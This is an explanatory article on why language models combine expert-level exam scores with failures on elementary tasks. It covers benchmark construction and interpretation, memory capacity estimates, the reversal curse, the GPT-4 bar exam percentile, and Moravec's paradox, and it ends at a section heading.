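# Uneven abilities in language models: vast knowledge, elementary failures, and whether human measures fit

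## What an uneven ability profile is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. The leading models of late 2026 solve very hard mathematics problems, write working software and recall facts from almost every field. They also make mistakes on elementary tasks, which are those most adults solve without training or special knowledge. Researchers and engineers call this unevenness jaggedness, meaning the degree to which a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. Jaggedness is easiest to see in a capability profile, which gives a separate score for each ability instead of averaging them into a single number.

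OpenAI reported in its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The company launched the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). A week later, Google published a test of 544 elementary prompts. One prompt shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word (Google, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, 2026). The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. Models from several companies got it wrong, according to the test's technical report, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026).

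GPT-6.2 Astra was the most reliable of the 18 models that Google tested. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that it answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. The test also scores "families" of four closely related prompts, with four attempts at each prompt, and Astra got every attempt right in only 92.4% of them. It therefore got at least one elementary answer wrong in about one family in thirteen, even though its predecessor had solved nearly all of FrontierMath.

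### How a model is made and tested

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers that turns a sequence of tokens into a probability for every token that might come next. During the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and, after each prediction, adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

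Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks each result against the known answer, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. A reward based on an answer that a computer can check is called a verifiable reward. Such rewards are plentiful in mathematics and programming, but not for tasks like judging whether a memo will offend its reader.

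A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) describes one that asks how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird. The score measures performance on those tasks, and a reader has to infer the ability behind it. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may fail a reasoning task because of its reasoning, its memory, its attention, or its ability to combine the three, and the score is the same in each case.

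### The jagged frontier

The word "jagged" entered the subject through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026). The study gave OpenAI's GPT-4 to management consultants at Boston Consulting Group and measured how it affected their work. It appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us* (2026).

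The experiment involved 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants without managerial roles. Everyone first did a task unaided as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work with no AI, the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or the same GPT-4 plus a short course on how to write instructions for it. Of the consultants, 385 received a job that pretests had confirmed GPT-4 could do, and the other 373 received one that the researchers had designed to make GPT-4 struggle.

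The job within GPT-4's abilities was to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. It consisted of 18 tasks, such as listing ideas, dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Graders who did not know which consultants had used AI scored the GPT-4 users' answers about 32% higher.

Those marks also show how to read a score against a reference group, the people with whom one compares it. On the graders' ten-point scale, consultants without AI averaged 4.38, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average) of 0.45. Consultants with GPT-4 and no course averaged 5.68. A z-score is the distance from the reference group's average, counted in that group's standard deviations:

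z = (5.68 − 4.38) / 0.45 ≈ 2.9

A percentile is the share of the reference group that scores lower. If the unaided consultants' marks follow a bell curve, a score of 5.68, which has a z-score of 2.9, is higher than about 99.8% of them. Among consultants who had GPT-4 but no course, the same score has a z-score of 0 because it is that group's average. A percentile can't be interpreted without knowing the reference group, which claims about models often leave out.

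On the other task, the consultants did worse with GPT-4. They had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete on its own, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the course, an average loss of 19 percentage points across the two GPT-4 groups. The course had helped a little with the shoes but seems to have hurt here, though the statistical evidence for a difference between the two GPT-4 groups is weak. Graders found the recommendations of consultants with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

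Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that one job outside the frontier is weak evidence for the frontier's shape. They picked that job because GPT-4 would fail at it, so the experiment shows that such jobs exist and that professionals do not spot them, but not how common they are. It also measured people using a model rather than the model alone. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 many times, so the 19 points are not a sound estimate for a 2026 model.

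The picture that has lasted is of a line drawn through tasks that look equally hard to a person, with the limit of what AI can do running back and forth across it. Looking back in *The Shape of AI*, an essay on his site One Useful Thing, Mollick explains the phrase similarly, saying that what the model did well and badly did not match human intuitions about which tasks are difficult.

The shorter phrase "jagged intelligence" came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. O'Toole (2026) reconstructs his exchange with Mollick about the term in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. On 25 July 2024, Karpathy offered the term as his own word for models that solve complex mathematics problems but stumble on "very dumb problems", such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the 2023 paper, and twenty minutes after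 that Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the earlier phrase. O'Toole thinks he probably had. By 2025, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, had used the phrase "artificial jagged intelligence" in an interview.

### Why one test tells so much about a person

Karpathy found this strange because he was comparing models with people. In a 2024 social media post quoted in The Indian Express, he wrote that human knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood". "Linearly" surely goes too far, but the correlation is real. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor that accounts for this the general factor, or *g*.

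A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose a mathematics test and a map-reading test correlate at 0.5 among adults. The best guess for someone's z-score in map-reading is then half their z-score in mathematics, so a person two standard deviations above average in mathematics would be expected to score about one above average in map-reading. Actual z-scores vary around this guess with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly one in eight people at that level in mathematics would score below the average adult in map-reading.

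So individual people are uneven too, and the professor who cannot find the station is not an anomaly. Predicting how a person will do on one test from how they did on another is uncertain, but usually right. It is more reliable still when predicting an elementary skill from a hard one, because most adults pass elementary tasks whatever their exam results, and hard skills often depend on easy ones. Hardly anyone learns calculus without first learning to add, so an employer does not test whether an applicant with a doctorate in physics can count.

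With language models, the bet can go badly wrong. The Indian Express reports that in summer 2025, systems built by Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. These chatbots may not have been the systems that solved the olympiad problems, but most people would assume that a teenager with an olympiad medal wouldn't make this mistake.

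An ability profile is jagged when this inference fails. It relies on two facts about people, that most adults pass the easy task and that adults who score well on one test tend to score well on others. Language models are outside that population and acquire their skills differently, by predicting text and by training on problems whose answers are checked automatically. Models may have regularities of their own, but finding them requires testing models.

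The definition therefore has to refer to what people expect. A pocket calculator has a far more uneven profile than any chatbot, but no one infers from its long division that it could replace an accountant. Dell'Acqua and colleagues define jaggedness as a mismatch between what AI can do and what one would expect from human abilities. Fang and colleagues use a narrower term, "ability inversion", for a model that does well on tasks people regard as advanced but remains unreliable on basic ones. A model that spoke fluent Finnish but no Estonian might be jagged without being inverted, since neither language is more basic than the other.

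An ability profile can be jagged even if people sometimes get the easy tasks wrong. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at Google's elementary questions, below GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8%, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same prompts. If the comparison holds even roughly, the model makes fewer mistakes than people do. Its mistakes attract attention because it can do much harder things. Kelly and colleagues selected for this contrast, accepting a question only if at least one model in a panel had got it wrong and the failure looked absurd beside what such models can otherwise do. A test built this way is good at finding such failures but doesn't measure how much everyday work is prone to them.

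People disagree about whether this unevenness will matter for long. The writer Tomas Pueyo has argued that human ability stays roughly constant while AI ability grows, so a model may eventually beat people even at the things it is relatively bad at. Its abilities would still be uneven, but the failures would be gone. Mollick doubts that the unevenness will stop mattering, because he thinks a system is only as useful as its weakest necessary part. He cites a project in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, helped researchers redo twelve systematic reviews of medical studies in two days, work that would ordinarily take about twelve working years. The model could not open supplementary files or email the original researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to fill them. The example is slightly awkward because a model without an email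 account lacks access more than ability, and a developer can supply the account.

Recent history partly supports Pueyo, because particular failures do tend to disappear. In spring 2026, The Indian Express reported that the leading systems had failed to master any of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that come without instructions and that untrained people can solve. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Google also says that frontier models made significant progress on its elementary prompts in the six months before it released the prompts.

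## Measuring what a model knows and reading its exam results

Most claims about a model's level begin with an exam. Exams suit language models, which have read about nearly everything an examiner might ask, and software can mark thousands of answers in minutes. Interpreting the scores is harder, because they depend on how the exam treats guessing and mean different things when compared with the scores of different groups of people.

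### Exams in every subject

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, an exam whose pattern later ones followed. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects, from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The marking software shows a model each question with four options, A to D, and takes the letter the model rates most probable as its answer.

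GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9%. Blind guessing earns 25%, so the figure flatters it. If a candidate knows a share k of the answers and guesses at the rest, the expected score s is

s = k + (1 − k) / 4

and therefore k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75. On this reckoning GPT-3 performed like someone who knew a quarter of the answers. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, which corresponds to 13%. Real candidates can often rule out an option or two, so k is only a rough guide, but it is a better one than the raw mark.

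Hendrycks and colleagues called the models' performance "lopsided". GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, barely above chance. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It could spell out PEMDAS, the acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic, but gave 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2.

The human comparison was odd too, because no single person performs at expert level in law, chemistry and medicine at once. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real test-takers where one was published (about 87% in medicine) and an educated guess elsewhere. Leading models have since passed 90%, which makes them broader than any one expert but leaves the exam almost useless for telling good models apart.

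The answers to GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, are harder to look up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields scored 34% after spending more than half an hour per question with full web access. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the right field scored 65%. Testers mostly use a subset of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond, on which GPT-4 scored 39% when the exam came out. Google reported a score of 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched the model in November 2025.

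Humanity's Last Exam, the source of the hummingbird question, was a response to this kind of saturation. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions had passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped to cut these to 2,500, of which 41% are mathematics.

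The models available when the exam was released did very badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and its o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 8.0%. Among later models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 25.3%. That November, Google claimed 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without search or other tools. Developers have had another year to improve their models since then.

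The early scores were low in large part because the filter kept questions that models had failed. GPT-4o's 2.7% therefore doesn't estimate how much specialist knowledge it had. The filter might also exaggerate the later rise in scores, since a new model of the same ability but with different weaknesses would get some of those questions right. This effect looks small, because Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet also came out after the exam and scored only 7.8%.

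The score also measures more than stored knowledge. The question about a hummingbird's tendons tests recall, but most of the mathematics has to be worked out. For models that reason before answering, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling in the length of their output, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then fell.

### How much fits in the weights

A model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, so nobody can open a model and read a list of facts. Much research suggests that the facts are held in the feed-forward layers, blocks of arithmetic that transform the model's internal representation of each token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) summarises this work, which describes such a layer as behaving like a lookup table. One group of weights responds to a pattern in the text so far, such as a question about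 where the Eiffel Tower stands, and another group then shifts the calculation towards a continuation, here "Paris". Researchers have traced individual facts to particular places in these layers and edited them there.

To find out how much the weights can hold, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people. (This is Yuanzhi Li, not the Bojie Li of the previous paragraph.) A program generated biographies by choosing each person's details at random, and the researchers trained models from scratch on nothing else. With random facts, one can calculate exactly how much there is to know. Picking one out of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. The program chose among 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, so each biography contains

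16.0 + 7.6 + 8.2 + 6.6 + 8.0 ≈ 47 bits

before one counts the name. A model that has learned nothing about someone gives the true birth date a probability of 1 in 67,200. If it gives a probability close to 1, it has stored about 16 bits.

The models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. Even models without feed-forward layers came close to 2 bits with the longer training, so facts can be stored elsewhere in a model.

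Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter in models of up to 20 million parameters. They trained the models on random strings of tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model must have memorised whatever it can predict about them. As the researchers added strings, the amount memorised rose until it reached a ceiling proportional to the model's size. The gap between 3.6 bits and Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits probably reflects what each team counted. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts from English sentences, and their models also had to learn the English. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used another set-up and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

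For comparison, Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult's long-term memory holds around a billion bits. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains the method. Landauer used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard music or nonsense syllables, and later answered questions about them. The questions were often multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory would register. He estimated how much people had retained by comparing their scores with those of people who had not seen or heard the material. They retained about 2 bits per second, whatever the material. At that rate, a person would accumulate 2.9 billion bits over 70 years of 16-hour days, before subtracting what they forget.

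For a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bits each:

10¹² × 2 = 2 × 10¹² bits, and 2 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 2,000

So the model could hold about 2,000 times as much as Landauer estimated for an adult. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits, so the model could store more than 140 times that amount.

The ratio of 2,000 is only a rough guide. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it becomes 3,600. Poor training text lowers it steeply. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk into each part of useful text, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, to 0.05 bits per parameter, which gives a ratio of 50. Landauer's figure is good only to a factor of ten either way, according to Merkle, and leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. A real model also has to fit grammar and reasoning into the same weights.

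The brain has between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and if each stores a few bits, a person has more raw capacity than the trillion-parameter model. Landauer's figure covers only what people demonstrably retain, and he speculated that having so much spare capacity makes human recall flexible. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an adult's knowledge of English takes only 12.5 million bits, most of it for the meanings of words. Still, by any of the estimates of usable memory, a large model holds far more facts than a person does, which is enough to explain why it can sit exams in 57 subjects.

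### Where recall fails

A model cannot store all of its training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Whether a model retains a fact depends largely on how often the fact appears in that text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through a large crawl of the web might include the capital of the United States a million times, but an obscure bridge's opening date only twice.

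Li tested the effect of obscurity directly by giving 201 models, without search access, 1,400 questions in seven tiers. The easiest tier covers facts that a tiny model gets right. In the hardest, models must, for example, name the research field and one real paper or colleague of a computer scientist with only 10 to 50 citations. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, answered 82.6% of all questions correctly and 67.4% of those in the second-hardest tier. The best models answered 22–28% correctly in the hardest tier, and some of those answers were lucky. Letting a model reason at length before answering helped with moderately obscure facts but not with the hardest, because reasoning cannot recover a date that the weights never stored. A search engine can find it, and products often include one, so this weakness matters less in ordinary work than in an exam.

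When recall fails, a model may invent an answer. For years Li has asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at his university. In 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest.

Ordinary scoring encourages invention, because a wrong answer costs no more than a blank. Short-fact tests such as OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) therefore count three outcomes: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)c from answering, so it gains by answering only if

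p > c / (1 + c)

Any guess is worth making when c = 0, but when c = 1 the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Li's main scores use c = 0, which puts cautious models at a disadvantage. Anthropic's Claude Opus line fell from 73.5% (version 4.6) to 67.6% (4.7) and then 61.9% (4.8). Li attributes the decline mostly to the newer versions refusing more often, and the order largely reverses under a mild penalty for wrong answers. Someone who saw only the c = 0 scores might conclude that the newer versions knew less.

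Humanity's Last Exam handles the problem differently, by requiring models to give a confidence from 0% to 100% with every answer. The calibration error is a typical gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. GPT-4o's was 89 percentage points, because it was nearly always wrong with high confidence. GPT-5's was 50, which is still very poor. Higher accuracy explains some of the improvement, because a model that is always confident becomes better calibrated when it is right more often. But GPT-5's accuracy was only about 23 points higher, while its calibration error was 39 points lower, so it was probably also less confident in its wrong answers.

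Recall can also depend on the direction of the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained existing models further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models rated Hawthorne no more likely than a random name. GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry with real facts. It named a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

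The way models learn explains much of this. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but not of A after B. People also find it easier to recite the alphabet forwards, but almost anyone would see that if Hawthorne composed the piece, its composer is Hawthorne. Models also make this inference when the sentence is in the prompt, so the problem is more in storage and retrieval than in logic. Golovneva and colleagues, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. Web text also states famous facts in both directions, so the curse should matter most for rare facts, which a model is already likely to miss.

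### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass to practise. The company put this around the top 10% of test-takers, and the result became a standard example of a machine doing professional work.

Eric Martínez questioned the percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). A score near the 90th percentile matches figures for people who sat the exam in February. Most candidates sit it in July, and many of those in February are there because they failed the previous July. They score lower than candidates in general, so a given mark beats more of them. Martínez estimated GPT-4's position among other groups:

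| People in the comparison | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The score is 298 in every row. If marks follow a bell curve, that score is about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean for the February candidates but just below the mean for those who passed. On the essays, the model is about one standard deviation below the mean for those who passed. Martínez also criticised how the essays were marked, so the essay column may also be uncertain for that reason.

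Which row to use depends on the claim. No percentile is needed to show that GPT-4 could pass, because its score of 298 was enough in every state that used the exam. Judging whether it writes about law as well as a lawyer requires the bottom right-hand figure. The "top 10%" figure, which describes a 2023 model, answers neither question, though it sounds like an answer to the second.

### What "PhD-level" covers

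When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that using the model was like having "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". People usually support such claims with scores on GPQA, because people with doctorates have also taken the exam and their scores are available for comparison.

The specialists' 65% is their score on the full set of 448 questions, whereas developers usually report results on Diamond. Diamond contains only questions that both checking specialists answered correctly, so this selection raises their scores on it and makes them unsuitable as a human baseline. In September 2024, OpenAI addressed this by recruiting other people with doctorates, who scored about 70% on Diamond, while its o1 model scored about 78%. The company said this meant o1 was better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

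"PhD-level" understates the models' knowledge in one way. A physicist with a doctorate is a specialist in only one of GPQA's three sciences, and people answering questions outside their field scored 34% even with web access. A model that scores 90% across all three has more scientific knowledge than any of the people in the comparison.

GPQA does not test the research required for a doctorate. Its questions are multiple-choice, and each has a known answer. A doctoral student has to find a question worth asking, choose a method and notice when the results make no sense, usually over several years. "Humanity's Last Exam", which introduces a harder test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, says that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously.

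In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on a task closer to a researcher's job. In 2016 the organisers of a causal inference conference had challenged statisticians to write one program that could analyse 7,700 datasets they had never seen. For each dataset, the program had to estimate how much a treatment had changed an outcome and how uncertain that estimate was. The organisers knew the true effects because they had simulated the data. Nine entries came from teams of statisticians with doctorates. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-5.2 Codex, an OpenAI programming model, 20 times and ran what it produced.

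Three of the 20 programs crashed. Five ran but gave absurd results, the worst with a typical error of more than 200 billion standard deviations, in a field where an effect of 0.8 counts as large. Eight were about as accurate as the middling human entries, but their uncertainty estimates were worse, and none matched the best human entries. Those eight all used an existing statistical package. The five with absurd results implemented another method from scratch and made mistakes such as giving extra weight to the people whose estimates had the most error.

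A benchmark that recorded only the model's best attempt would have made the model look like a competent statistician. An employer who ran it once would have had a 40% chance of getting one of the eight good programs and the same chance of getting a crash or nonsense. The human entries also varied, but none came anywhere near billions.

The comparison favors the human entrants, however. People who enter a causal inference competition are not typical PhD holders, or even typical statisticians. They chose what to submit and presumably tested it first, whereas the researchers accepted each of the model's programs as written. A test run on made-up data would have exposed the worst of them. Perrett and colleagues respond to the objection that better instructions would have helped by saying that whoever wrote them would be supplying the expertise. That is true of advice about statistics, but hardly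 of "run it and check the output", which any manager could say. The study also covers only one task and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced.

By contrast, on GDPval, OpenAI's own collection of work samples from professional jobs, GPT-5.2 did as well as or better than the human professional 74.9% of the time. Perrett and colleagues quote this figure but distrust it. The result is compatible with the statistics contest, because a model can win most comparisons of finished work and still occasionally make a catastrophic error, and a win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. The win rate matters more for a first draft that someone will check, but the catastrophic errors matter more for an analysis that goes straight into a hospital's treatment guidelines.

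### What an exam score can support

An exam tests only a sample of the abilities a job requires. The bar exam tests knowledge of legal rules and a few hours of writing about invented cases, but not interviewing a frightened client or noticing an error in a document filed two months earlier. Licensing boards still accept a pass as evidence of these untested abilities. This is reasonable for people, because most candidates have spent three years at law school, and people who have the tested abilities tend to have the others too. A model's pass is good evidence that it knows the rules and can write about cases, though the questions may have been in its training data. Its ability to interview clients or notice past errors has to be tested separately.

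Exam scores can provide real information about models, and Li's quiz of 1,400 trivia questions is the best example. Among 93 models whose developers publish their size, the number of parameters accounts for 91% of the variation in scores, and each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. Li also hid each model in turn and estimated its size from its quiz score alone. The typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5, and 72% were within a factor of two. The scores could not predict size this well if they were noise or merely showed which models had seen the quiz.

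Models' ranking on the quiz's third tier, 200 questions of middling obscurity, correlates at 0.965 with their overall ranking. The correlation is slightly inflated because the third tier counts towards the total, but it means that a model's score on one sample of facts is a good guide to its score on others. Such regularities hold among models, whether or not they hold among people, and researchers have used them to build scales of general ability.

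Test scores are a less reliable guide from one kind of ability to another. Li cites the finding that a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters can match a 2023 model with 70 billion on MMLU, because developers have learned to get more reasoning out of each parameter. But among 100 models released between 2023 and 2026, newer ones knew hardly any more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. The smaller model could therefore match the larger one on MMLU but score about 16 points lower on Li's quiz.

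## Predicting where it will fail with Moravec's paradox

A rule that predicted which elementary tasks a model will fail would save a lot of testing. The best-known candidate is Moravec's paradox, named after the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec. It is the observation that programmers can easily make computers do things people find hard, such as logic and chess, but struggle to make them do things people find easy, such as seeing and walking. People now often state a stronger version, that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI and vice versa. If that were true, it would predict where a language model fails.

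### Robots and building blocks

The idea grew out of frustration with robots. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, argued that computers were too slow by a factor of about a million. He estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding edges, each on an image of a million points. A PDP-10, a research computer of the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it fell short by a factor of

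10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", doubted that speed was the main thing AI lacked. If the eye processes ten images a second, Moravec's figures imply that a PDP-10 could do all the eye's work on one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. McCarthy pointed out in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to show a program that could see, even if slowly.

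Marvin Minsky had run into similar trouble at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1960s, when he and Seymour Papert built a robot to stack children's blocks. They and their students wrote hundreds of small programs for its camera and mechanical hand. They struggled even to keep the robot from reusing blocks already in its tower. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky recalled that everyday problems proved much more complicated than the puzzles adults consider hard. He concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". People notice their mental processes mainly when they go wrong, so Minsky advised against trusting offhand judgments about which tasks are simple.

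The usual statement of the paradox comes from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes this passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 critique.

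In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) roughly estimated that the average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. His university had built desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

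Others drew similar lessons. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought early researchers had wrongly equated intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 1994 that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

Allen Newell, another founder of the field, called the idea a "myth" before Moravec's book appeared. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), he traced it to a split among researchers between 1955 and 1965. Those who wrote programs to manipulate symbols worked on games and theorems, while those who modelled networks and continuous signals worked on recognising letters and speech. Each group worked on the tasks its methods handled most easily. Newell didn't offer evidence that the idea was false, but his history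 suggests that it came partly from how researchers had divided the work.

### The argument from evolution

Moravec explained the paradox by natural selection. His argument, with Minsky's point about awareness as its third step, runs as follows:

1. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.
2. The longer natural selection works on a skill, the more efficient the brain's machinery for it becomes.
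3. Efficient machinery runs without conscious effort, so old skills feel easy.
4. Engineers find highly refined machinery harder to reproduce than crude machinery.

If all four steps hold, skills that feel effortless should be hard to build into machines. The popular version of the paradox also needs skills that require effort to be easy to build, which the argument doesn't show, because a recent skill may be hard to build for some other reason.

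The second step is too simple. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) points out that basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that for a skill to be highly optimised, selection must also have strongly rewarded improvement in it. An animal gains little from communicating well if the others communicate badly, but it gains a lot from seeing a predator first. Erdil concludes that the human skills that run on highly optimised algorithms are those that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. Perception and movement qualify, but language and abstract reasoning are too new.

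He reaches algorithms by elimination. One system can outperform another because it uses more computation, more data or better algorithms. Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. A person lives for roughly 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so growing up takes

10⁹ × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶) = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

Leading AI systems already matched or exceeded that in 2024, and they trained on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime. He reasons that where people still did better, the brain must have had the better algorithm. The human genome is too small to encode the finished skills. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which hold at most 6 billion bits, while 100 trillion synapses at 8 bits each would hold more than 100,000 times as much. Genes can therefore specify the brain's layout, its way of learning and some instincts, but each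 person has to learn the rest.

Erdil also proposes a measurable predictor of which tasks machines will master early. After equal training, the best people should be much better at these tasks than the typical person. He reasons that natural selection has left people much alike in the skills it worked on hardest, and that people tend to call a task easy when the best are not much better than the average. On this basis he expected AI to take over much of mathematics, software engineering and digital art before plumbing, surgery or car repair. His prediction about mathematics seems right so far, judging by GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score. But mathematics also offers plenty of verifiable rewards, so one would expect the same result without any evolutionary theory.

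Narayanan questions an assumption behind the argument, that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that a machine can have without the older abilities beneath it. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks. They worked in small worlds with complete rules and broke down on real problems, where reasoning requires common sense. On this view, chess was easy for computers because its rules are complete, but reasoning in general was never easy for them. Narayanan considered AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research still "very much unsolved" at the start of 2026, because a program can get verifiable rewards from millions of chess games but not from legal arguments. His judgment may date quickly, though the reason for it may hold longer.

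### Why the pattern may be an illusion

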